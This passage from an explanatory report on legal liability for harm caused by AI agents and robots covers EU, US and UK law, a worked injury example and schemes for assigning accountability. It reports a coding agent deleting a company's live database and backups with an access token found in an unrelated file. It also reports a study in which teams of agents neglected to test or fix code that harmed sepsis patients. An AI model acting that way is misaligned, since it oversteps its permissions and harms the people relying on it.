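But nobody can tell from these cases how often either outcome occurs, because they became public only after someone died, sued or spoke to a journalist. If a company reprimands an engineer for approving an agent's faulty change, or quietly refunds a customer, the public will probably never hear of it. The unpublicized cases could include far more blamed employees than the famous ones do, or far more companies that paid without argument. To find out, researchers would need a sample that doesn't depend on publicity, such as every serious incident at a group of companies over several years, with a record of what each person could have done and what happened to them afterwards.

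## How the law divides liability between employee, employer and developer

Most legal disputes after an accident are about money. Under vicarious liability, a rule much older than AI, an employer usually has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them well. The injured person can generally sue the employee too but seldom has a reason to, because the employer has more money and usually insurance.

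An internal sign-off rule determines who gets disciplined more than who pays compensation. If an engineer approves an agent's change and it wipes a customer's data, the customer will claim against the company, whatever name is in the approval log. The company may then want to recover the money from the engineer, but the law often makes this hard. Dutch law allows it only if the employee acted intentionally or with deliberate recklessness. California requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs. English law allows employers to recover the money in principle, but British insurers agreed in the 1950s not to use this right unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully.

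This protection does not extend to criminal law, as Vasquez's conviction after the Uber crash showed. Vicarious liability also requires that an employee was at fault, and an AI agent is not an employee. If everyone who worked with the agent behaved reasonably, a claimant has to show that the company itself was careless, for example by giving one reviewer 60 changes a day. The approval log could support that claim, because it records how many changes the reviewer approved and how quickly.

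### When the injured person works there

In the United States, workers' compensation, a system of state insurance laws, pays an injured employee's medical costs and part of the lost wages regardless of who was at fault. In return, the employee usually cannot sue the employer. Most states also protect colleagues, so the employee cannot sue a shift supervisor who failed to press the stop button. There are exceptions, mainly for deliberate harm, and Texas lets private employers opt out.

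Workers' compensation does not pay for pain and suffering, and it rarely replaces a full wage. A seriously injured worker who wants more has to sue someone other than her employer, usually the company that made the robot or the integrator that built the cell. This is why Robert Williams's family sued the maker of the retrieval system rather than his employer, Ford. If a worker wins such a suit, the compensation insurer can normally recover its payments from the damages.

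The maker often cannot recover part of the compensation from the employer unless the employer agreed to this in the sales contract. A maker can therefore end up paying for an accident that happened largely because the factory had too few supervisors. This also gives makers a reason to fill their handbooks with warnings and instructions to watch the machine closely, which can help them in court but can also require closer monitoring than any supervisor could manage.

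### What the AI Act requires of developers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out in unusual detail what human oversight should involve. Its oversight rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that recruits staff or monitors their performance, and AI that acts as a safety component in an electricity or water network. The European Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

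Article 14 covers the developer. The text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
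- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. An employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. The deployer must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that following the instructions could create a serious risk, it must suspend use of the system and inform the developer and the authorities.

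Neither article places a duty on the supervisor. The developer must make oversight possible, and the deployer must give the supervisor the means to do it, which is close to what Sterz and colleagues think effective supervision requires. A supervisor who has no training, or no authority to stop the system, could argue that her employer breached its duty. But the Act does not define "necessary support", and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. Like the Machinery Regulation, the Act sets no limit on how many machines one person may oversee.

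Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act makes the developer responsible for helping people stay aware of automation bias, although the bias also depends on workload, motivation and how the employer organises the work, factors the developer rarely controls. They also think the duty will be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system may require knowing what the correct decision would have been, which is often unknown. They suggest that the technical standards written for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. That would help more than a warning about bias in the manual, because being aware of the bias doesn't give a supervisor more time to check the system's output.

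A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller firms. The fine goes into public funds, so someone hurt by the system has to use other laws to get compensation, although a breach may help to prove that the company was at fault.

### The Digital Omnibus

These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

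A developer that has put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. A factory could therefore buy a system in 2029 that lawfully lacks the oversight features in Article 14.

The Omnibus makes a bigger change for industrial robots because it moves machinery out of the main part of the AI Act. Articles 14 and 26 will no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules for developers, such as those on human oversight, quality management, logs and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until suitable machinery standards exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply.

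*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the new regulation, describes the protection as moved, not dropped. This is fair for machine design, but the Commission does not have to carry over Article 26. A factory will have no duty under the AI Act to give a robot's supervisor the competence, training, authority and support that a company must give someone overseeing recruitment software.

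A 1989 EU directive on workplace safety requires employers to protect workers in every aspect of their work and to train them. Under the directive, workers' own safety obligations do not reduce the employer's responsibility. That is a good argument against a company rule that makes the supervisor responsible for every accident in her cell. But the directive predates learning machines and does not specifically require an employer to give a supervisor the authority to overrule such a machine.

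Software that only decides where to grip a part may avoid the new requirements. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for efficiency or convenience is a safety component only if its failure would endanger someone. Gripping software could meet that test, because a dropped casting can injure people. But AI in a product is high-risk only if the law also requires an outside body to check the product before sale. The Machinery Regulation requires this check for learning software that performs a safety function, and gripping probably does not count as one.

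Coding agents are also mostly outside Articles 14 and 26, because writing ordinary software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Companies that deploy them have only a general duty to take measures that support staff in learning about AI. Before the Omnibus weakened this duty, companies had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about it. So the EU's most detailed rules on human oversight will not directly protect either the shift supervisor at a robot cell or the engineer who signs off an agent's changes.

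### Paying for a defective product

The AI Act regulates companies before anything goes wrong. For compensation afterwards, the EU has revised its Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new version into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, it covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a correction of the original date.

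Lawyers long argued about whether software was a product under the previous directive, which dates from 1985. Under the new directive, software is a product, including AI, whether it comes inside a machine or separately. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. Several firms can be liable for the same harm, including the maker of the finished product, the maker of a defective component, and anyone who substantially modifies the product after sale. A factory that retrains a robot's model or alters its work cell could therefore become liable as a manufacturer.

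A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. This partly answers Matthias, because the manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by showing that nobody programmed the harmful behaviour. It has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, though countries may remove this defence. Failing to predict which pick would fail should not be enough for the defence if the manufacturer's own tests showed that some would.

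The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them. For someone without access to the model or its logs, this could be almost impossible, so the directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, lists this among the main procedural changes, along with presumptions that the company can rebut. A court must presume that a product was defective if:

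- the company does not disclose evidence as ordered
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- it obviously malfunctioned in normal use

Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The presumptions help claimants most when a system fails in a way anyone can recognise, and would help less when a subtle error causes harm in a system that seemed to work.

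The directive also covers more kinds of damage, including psychological harm and property damage of any amount, according to a summary by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026). But only natural persons can claim, and not for property they use exclusively for work. This excludes much of the damage that AI agents do in industry. If a coding agent deletes a company's database, for example, the company gets nothing under the directive and has to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier, which may well limit what the supplier owes.

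People's protection will also depend on where they live. In June 2026, only about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many were making no progress. A directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another. An injured person in a country that misses the deadline will therefore mostly have to rely on existing national rules, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

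The directive does not cover claims against a deployer that merely used an AI system carelessly. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make those claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and argues for a new attempt. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided over whether to bring the rules back.

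### No blaming the AI in California

The United States has no federal law on who pays for harm done by AI, so claims depend mostly on each state's rules on negligence and defective products. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to a model's developer, an integrator that adapts it and the company that uses it. It would also apply to an employee sued for their own use of the AI.

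Almost nobody seems to have needed the rule yet. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no case in which the defence had succeeded. It gave the example of Air Canada, which failed to persuade a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed that earlier version because they feared courts would read it as excluding all evidence about the AI, even evidence about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. The final law explicitly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

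California's AB 316 bars a developer from arguing that "the agent did it", but the developer can still argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the agent would do. That was always the stronger defense in a negligence case. The law also does not stop a company from blaming its reviewer. It is still useful because it keeps the dispute on what people did and could have known, but it does not make negligence easier for an injured person to prove.

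Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, proposes that courts should sometimes let a case against an AI model's developer go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would apply if the model did something that would closely resemble a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or that clearly fell short of the safety people can legitimately expect. Courts already apply a similar doctrine to products that malfunction. The proposal would help someone whose files an agent destroyed after being told to leave them alone, but it would do little for someone injured by a failed grip when everybody expected 40 grips in a thousand to fail.

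Congress is considering proposals that would go further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, followed by a discussion draft. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger rules.

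This would reverse the usual order of blame by starting with the company furthest from the accident. It best fits cases such as an agent breaking into another firm's computers, where the victim never agreed to deal with the AI. It is less clear how it would treat a deployer that gave the agent far too much access. If the developer always paid, deployers would have less reason to be careful. Maloy is the draft's only Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

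Other bills show how widely American lawmakers disagree about liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on developers' and deployers' liability. By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for critical harms. The protection would cover developers that did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, so a negligent developer that had published both could escape liability.

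### Britain's line between driving and being driven

Britain has gone furthest in protecting a machine's user from liability, but only for road vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes between cars that help a driver and cars that drive themselves. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software company, is responsible for how the car drives. If the car breaks traffic rules, regulators can fine this company or suspend its authorisation.

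To meet the threshold, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it, or monitoring it or the road in order to step in immediately. The government must set safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. A car that needs someone to watch the road all the time does not meet the threshold, however rarely they have to act. Neither the Uber test car nor a Tesla on Autopilot would have met it, so Vasquez and McGee would have had no protection.

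The user-in-charge still has some duties, such as staying fit to drive and making sure the car is insured. The car can also signal them to take over, but it has to give them enough time. If they ignore the signal, they become responsible for what happens once that time runs out. An earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate victims of a self-driving car accident first, then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

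This arrangement matches people's duties to the control they have much better than most company standards do. A company cannot have a car authorised as self-driving if it relies on the person inside to take over without warning. But a company that wants to avoid responsibility can keep calling its system driver assistance. The Act partly deals with this by making it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it drives itself.

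Drivers cannot use the protection yet. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. The government has aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 the government brought forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme. The Act does not cover robots in factories, and Britain has no similar threshold for them.

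### One dropped casting under two legal systems

Suppose a factory installs a new robot cell in March 2027. The arm, which uses a trained model to choose its grip, drops a heavy metal casting. The casting slides through a gap in the barrier and breaks an assembler's foot. Her medical costs and lost earnings come to 180,000 euros or dollars, and a court values her pain and suffering at 120,000. The casting also wrecks a measuring instrument the factory owns, worth 40,000.

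The court assigns 50% of the fault to the integrator because of the gap, 20% to the model's developer because it had not warned anyone that oily castings slip, and 30% to the factory because one supervisor was watching three cells. The supervisor saw the slip but pressed the button too late.

If the factory is in the Netherlands, and Dutch law by then follows the new directive, the assembler can claim from the integrator as the cell's manufacturer. If the gap broke a mandatory rule on falling or ejected objects, the court will presume that the cell was defective. The developer may also be liable if its model was a defective component. A grip that fails at a known rate may or may not make the model defective, but the missing warning strengthens the assembler's case.

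If both companies are liable, she can collect the full €300,000 from either. The factory's 30% does not reduce her claim, and whoever pays can seek a contribution from the others. She could also sue her employer, which under Dutch law is liable unless it proves it met its duty of care or that she was deliberately reckless. The employer would find that difficult to prove, because it had one supervisor for three cells.

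In California, workers' compensation covers the injured worker's treatment and part of her wages, and she generally cannot sue the factory or the supervisor. She can sue the integrator and the developer for a defective product without proving that either was careless. American courts have not settled whether software sold separately is a product, but software built into a robot is easier to classify as one. Under AB 316, the developer cannot argue in its defense that the model chose the grip by itself, but it can argue that the gap in the barrier and the shortage of supervisors contributed to the injury.

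California treats her two kinds of loss differently. Defendants who are liable must between them cover all of her financial loss, but their payment for pain and suffering does not include the share of fault that belongs to her employer. Before any adjustment for workers' compensation she has already received, she can recover:

180,000 + 0.7 × 120,000 = $264,000

Nobody pays her the other $36,000.

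| | Netherlands | California |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against the employer | Yes, unless it met its duty of care | Usually only workers' compensation |
| Claim against integrator and developer | Yes, if the cell or model was defective | Yes, if the cell or model was defective |
| Effect of the employer's 30% | None on her claim against the makers | Reduces damages for pain and suffering |
| Most she can recover | €300,000 | $264,000, before adjustments |
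| The factory's instrument | Outside the directive, so mainly a matter of contract | Contract, or possibly a negligence claim |
| The supervisor | Unlikely to pay | Unlikely to pay |

The AI Act barely affects either result. In the Netherlands, the machinery rules that will reflect it may not apply until August 2028, more than a year after the factory installed the cell. A factory rule making the supervisor "fully responsible" for the cell would not make her liable for any of the 300,000 in either place. She could still lose her job because of the rule, and if prosecutors investigated, they might well read it before the staffing plan.

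### Human oversight as a standard of care

Outside product liability, many cases depend on whether a company took reasonable care. Courts and legislators could decide that reasonable care with a semi-autonomous system means having a trained person who approves its actions or can stop it.

Such a standard has practical advantages. Judges and juries understand it, and an injured person can easily show that nobody was watching, whereas proving that a model was poorly trained requires expensive experts. It also gives companies a reason to train people and give them a working stop button. A person can notice dangers that no programmer thought to test for, such as a colleague standing behind the guard. For high-risk systems, Articles 14 and 26 already give European courts a fairly concrete list of what oversight should include.

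But people often oversee machines badly, and a legal standard doesn't make them better at it. A rule that treats human approval as proof of care would reward minimal oversight, such as having a person click "approve" all day. It could also shift the dispute to that person's conduct. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that how closely the overseer followed the developer's instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. The longer and more demanding the instructions are, the easier it will be to find one that the overseer broke.

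American courts sometimes test for negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a company's coding agent attempts ten dangerous commands a year, and each would cost $50,000 if it ran, for an expected loss of $500,000. Having engineers approve every command costs $20,000 of their time.

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and its automatic check blocked 89%. At those rates, human approval alone would prevent $68,000 of harm, so omitting it would be careless if nothing better existed. The automatic check would prevent $445,000. Adding human approval to the check would cost $20,000 and prevent only about another $3,000 of harm, but a court that required human approval in every case would make the company pay for it anyway. Such a court might also excuse a company that had a person clicking "approve" but never installed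 the check.

The testers may not be typical, though, and even a small improvement would be worth $20,000 for a command that could kill someone. The result depends on numbers that vary by workplace, which is a good reason not to make one form of oversight the standard for all of them. It would be better for courts to treat a person's approval as evidence of care only if the company can show that the review worked, for example with its reviewers' workloads and the results of tests with planted errors. A company that has never measured whether its reviewers catch errors has little basis for telling a court that it relied on them.

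## Other ways to assign responsibility as autonomy grows

If a company finds that its reviewers catch few errors, it needs to make someone else responsible for what its AI agents do or give the reviewers a more manageable responsibility. In a survey that Kleppe and colleagues cite, 69% of executives agreed that holding agentic AI accountable requires new ways of managing. Most proposals move responsibility to someone with more authority or to the company as a whole, though one would move it to the machine itself.

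### One owner for the whole system

Romanchuk and Bondar's responsibility vacuum arises partly because nobody owns a whole batch of decisions. The obvious remedy is to name an owner, who would answer for how many agents run, what they can access, which checks their work must pass and how many faults get through. She would not have to certify that every change is correct, but she would need the power to cut the number of agents, withdraw their permissions and halt a release.

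Some problems are easier to see at this level. The reviewer who could check only 12 of the day's 60 changes had a 49% chance of finding at least one faulty change. If every day is similar, an owner who looks at five days of results has a 97% chance of learning that the agents are producing faulty changes (1 − 0.505⁵). She still won't know which of the unchecked changes are faulty, but she has good reason to slow the agents down.

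Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, wants one named executive to be responsible for the whole system, not just the vendor's model inside it. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, reasons that much of an agent's behaviour comes from how people connected its models, tools and permissions. He would also ask who would find out first if the system changed its own configuration.

An accident in April 2026 shows why the owner's responsibilities have to be broad. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes how a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a car rental platform, along with its backups. Jeremy Crane, the company's founder, had given the agent a routine task in a test environment. When a credential did not match, the agent decided to delete a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Someone reviewing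 only the task would have had no reason to open that file, but an owner of the whole system would have needed to know which tokens existed and what each could delete.

But other companies held some of the relevant controls. One firm supplied the coding tool, another the model and a third the storage. The owner could choose between suppliers and restrict what she gave their products, but she could not redesign them. If her employer gives her the title but not the power to reduce the number of agents, she is in the same position as the overloaded reviewer.

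### A senior manager with a legal duty

British financial regulation gives named senior managers a personal legal duty. Since 2016, anyone taking a senior role at a bank has needed a regulator's approval and a written statement of what they are responsible for. The regime now also covers insurers and most other financial firms. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but only if they prove that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

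A regulator has already applied the regime to a computer system failure. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new platform, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. In 2023, the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, formerly the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. TSB had already been fined £48.65 million. A manager who accepts an AI company's word that its agent is safe could be in a similar position.

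This arrangement fixes the failure in the Uber case, where no individual had to answer in court for removing the second driver. Someone's statement of responsibilities would have covered that decision. The duty is also fair to the manager because it requires reasonable steps, not perfect results.

This approach depends on a regulator that can approve and punish managers, which most factories and software firms do not have. British safety law lets prosecutors charge a director whose consent, connivance or neglect led to a company's offence, but it doesn't require the company to name that person in advance. A firm could adopt the written statements voluntarily, but it alone would judge whether its manager had taken reasonable steps, and it might prefer not to investigate.

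Punishing one senior person can also end an inquiry too early. *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the example of Boeing, whose chief executive lost his job after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The article instead proposes "narrative responsibility", which means mapping the real story behind a failure, spreading ownership across teams and making reflection a regular practice. Companies should do the mapping, but spreading ownership is riskier because it could recreate the problem of many hands that a named manager was supposed to solve.

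Studies also disagree on which senior person to name. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) reports a wide range of answers, including the technology chief, the vendor and the board.

### What the expert panel said

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked their panel of AI experts whether they agreed with a deliberately blunt statement: "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that, of the 29 who responded, 55% agreed, 17% strongly agreed, 10% were neutral and 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed.

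Most of those in the majority worried that people would make excuses to avoid responsibility. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore described the failure as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, pointed out that people build agents, companies deploy them and someone profits from their decisions.

Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, arguing that treating agents this way does not necessarily make governance fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management rejected the approach for high-stakes decisions but thought it might be fine for other decisions.

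The two sides may disagree less than the votes suggest, because the statement combines two ideas. A company can plan for an agent that chooses its own steps without treating the agent as responsible for them. Such planning, which might include limiting the agent's permissions, is ordinary engineering caution. Chesterman and Surman were objecting to treating the agent as responsible.

Two of the article's recommendations conflict in a more practical way. The first is to "Name a human accountable for every decision", because courts, regulators and boards need someone to hold responsible. The next is to "Govern the system, not the agent", which extends responsibility to the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who decided how it would be used. SmarterArticles sees a tension here because naming one person is much easier than arranging shared responsibility, and a court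 or newspaper will look for the name first.

The two recommendations conflict mainly because of the words "every decision". Nobody can meaningfully be accountable for each of thousands of automated actions. The recommendations are reasonably compatible if the company instead names someone for each system and makes it part of that person's job to get answers from the developer and the people who set the targets. The company would also have to publish, or at least record, what that person asked for and who refused it. Otherwise an investigator will find the person's name but no record of, for example, a budget request their boss turned down.

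### When AI agents leave the problem to each other

Some of the best evidence that naming one responsible party can work comes from all-AI teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000.

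The program could not catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within budget. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, so the program would miss at least half the cases. Catching 95% would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to miss and by how much.

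Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points with two less capable models.

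Much of the difference seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted statistically for these three behaviors, the advantage shrank to about 4 points.

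They then tried several ways to close the gap. In one, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program's safety and free to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements.

| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Safety document | 15 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and document | 32 |

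The combination was the most reliable across the five models, while the lead alone gave uneven results with two of them. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. The last result is relevant to any company whose rules make safety everyone's responsibility.

The results were weaker on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. The gap between teams and single agents was 3 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility clearly helped explain it for only one model. All five models came from Anthropic, and an Anthropic model also read the transcripts to judge how the agents behaved.

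People leave problems to each other too. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. This might suggest that a human team also needs a safety lead.

A human team may well need a lead, but the experiment with agents cannot establish that. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the agents were partly just following instructions, since developers train them to stay within an assigned task. A new instruction can change that behavior. A human lead gets tired, has a deadline and may not dare to delay a launch that her boss has promised to a customer. Her colleagues may check less because she is there. The software lead could also change anyone's work without asking, an authority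 that companies often withhold from people.

The experiment also measured whether a team prevented harm, not who should be held responsible afterwards, and nobody disciplined the safety lead when its program missed a case.

### Autonomy that a system earns

A company can also give an agent more freedom in steps, as the agent proves reliable. A new agent might only suggest changes, then make small ones that people check later, and eventually work alone within fixed limits. Whoever approves each step is responsible for whether the evidence justified it, and needs the power to return the agent to an earlier step.

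Singapore's government has encouraged something like this. Its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises companies to limit in advance what an agent can do, decide which steps need a person's approval, and introduce agents gradually while monitoring them. In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes at an international meeting in Singapore identified ten principles for managing agents, including giving an agent as little access as possible, validating it before deployment, continuing to check it while it runs, and being able to interrupt it. The participants found that practice was less mature for groups of agents working together, and that no company could make agents reliable alone.

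In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, experienced users gradually switched to automatic approval without a manager deciding that they should. Earned autonomy addresses this problem by granting autonomy in stages, so someone has to make that decision and give reasons for it.

A company needs more evidence when a failure would do more harm. If an agent fails once in 1,000 actions on average, it has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 in a row without failing. A company that sees 3,000 actions without a failure can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. At 200 actions a day, that takes 15 days. To be as confident that an agent deletes a live database less than once in 100,000 actions, the company would need to see about 300,000 actions without a deletion, which would take more than four years. By then the developer would have replaced the model several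 times, and each replacement weakens the old evidence.

Conditions also change. The palletising arm might have qualified for more autonomy by handling thousands of matt cartons before the supplier switched to the glossier film. A sensible scheme would return the arm to an earlier stage whenever someone changed the packaging, but this would work only if the person in charge of the scheme heard about the change.

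A good record can also mislead by hiding the errors that workers corrected. According to AIhub, workers near an AI system continuously do corrective work that prevents failures, and others then credit the system with the resulting reliability. Suppose the arm completes 3,000 picks without dropping a carton, but only because the supervisor quietly straightened 15 cartons that would have fallen. The arm's own failure rate is about one in 200. The company should count her corrections as failures before deciding whether to remove her, because the good record depends on them.

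Staged autonomy works best for frequent, minor mistakes, because a company can learn from them quickly. For rare, serious mistakes, permissions that prevent the system from taking the harmful action are a better safeguard than a long clean record.

### Making the company pay regardless of fault

Under strict liability, whoever runs a dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, even if everyone was careful. Europe's product liability rules already treat makers of defective products roughly this way. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed extending strict liability to operators of high-risk AI, with payments capped at €2 million for death or injury. The Commission instead made a fault-based proposal, which it later withdrew.

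If a bracket breaks a worker's wrist even though everyone took reasonable care, strict liability would help her, because she would not have to show that anyone was careless.

Strict liability would also change which machines a company buys. Suppose a fleet of learning robots causes injuries costing €60,000 a year even with every reasonable precaution. An extra sensor would cost €90,000 a year and prevent €40,000 of harm. Leaving it out is not careless under the usual economic test, so under a fault rule the injured people bear the €60,000. Under strict liability, the company pays instead, but it still has no financial reason to buy the sensor. However, if the learning robots save it only €50,000 a year compared with simpler ones, it now has a reason to use the simpler ones. Matthias thought society would not give up learning machines, but some warehouse operators might if they had to pay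 the whole cost.

Lawmakers would still have to choose which company pays. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. SmarterArticles describes a Harvard group's proposal to sort agents much as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, and to hold liable whoever actually controls the agent. This is appealing, but several parties often share that control. At PocketOS, Crane set the task, the model's developer shaped the agent's behavior through training, and the storage company decided what a token could delete. A law could make the deployer pay the victim first and then recover a share from the others, as British insurers will be able to do for self-driving cars.

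Strict liability determines who pays the victim but does little else. A company can insure against the cost and carry on as before. A small company may go bankrupt before it pays anything, so proposals like the European Parliament's usually include compulsory insurance. The rule also does not prevent a company from paying the victim and then dismissing the supervisor.

### Why few people want AI to be a legal person

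In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not take it up. In 2020, the Parliament itself said that AI systems should not have legal personality. The US states of Idaho and Utah have passed laws ruling out legal personality for AI.

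The case for treating AI as a legal person starts with companies, which already are legal persons. In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), the philosopher Christian List explains his theory that firms and states can be agents with goals of their own. The *Q&A* also discusses whether the theory fits groups of AI agents, which existing laws, written for individuals and organisations, do not clearly cover. If the theory does fit, making such a group a legal person would at least give victims one defendant instead of five.

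However, being an agent is not enough to make an AI system a useful defendant. *Don't Blame the Bot* (Trent, 2026) observes that an AI agent cannot be fired, explain itself to a regulator or absorb the cost of a mistake. Some of this could change, since newer systems can produce an explanation of sorts and a law could require each robot to hold €1 million of insurance. But someone would have to pay for that insurance, and a law could just as easily make the company buy it without creating a new legal person.

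The stronger objection is about incentives. If a robot were the only one liable, its owner could give it few assets and let it go bankrupt after an accident. Companies already use subsidiaries this way, and courts only sometimes hold the parent company liable. A subsidiary at least has directors, who have duties and a reputation to lose.

Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that property law can deal with agents that seem to have no owner, a case where personhood might seem more useful. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that when agents create further agents without instructions, nobody owns the new ones. Fagan's answer is that if people can trace an agent to its originator, the originator owns it, much as the owner of a cow owns the calf. If they can't, the first person to gain access and take custody should own it. For agents that cost more to capture than they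 are worth, Fagan proposes bounties.

In industry, the first rule would probably settle most cases, because companies pay for the accounts their agents run on. Under the second rule, few people would want to take custody of an agent that has been damaging other firms' data if they thought they might become liable for that damage. The bounties only partly address this problem.

### Tracking and tracing

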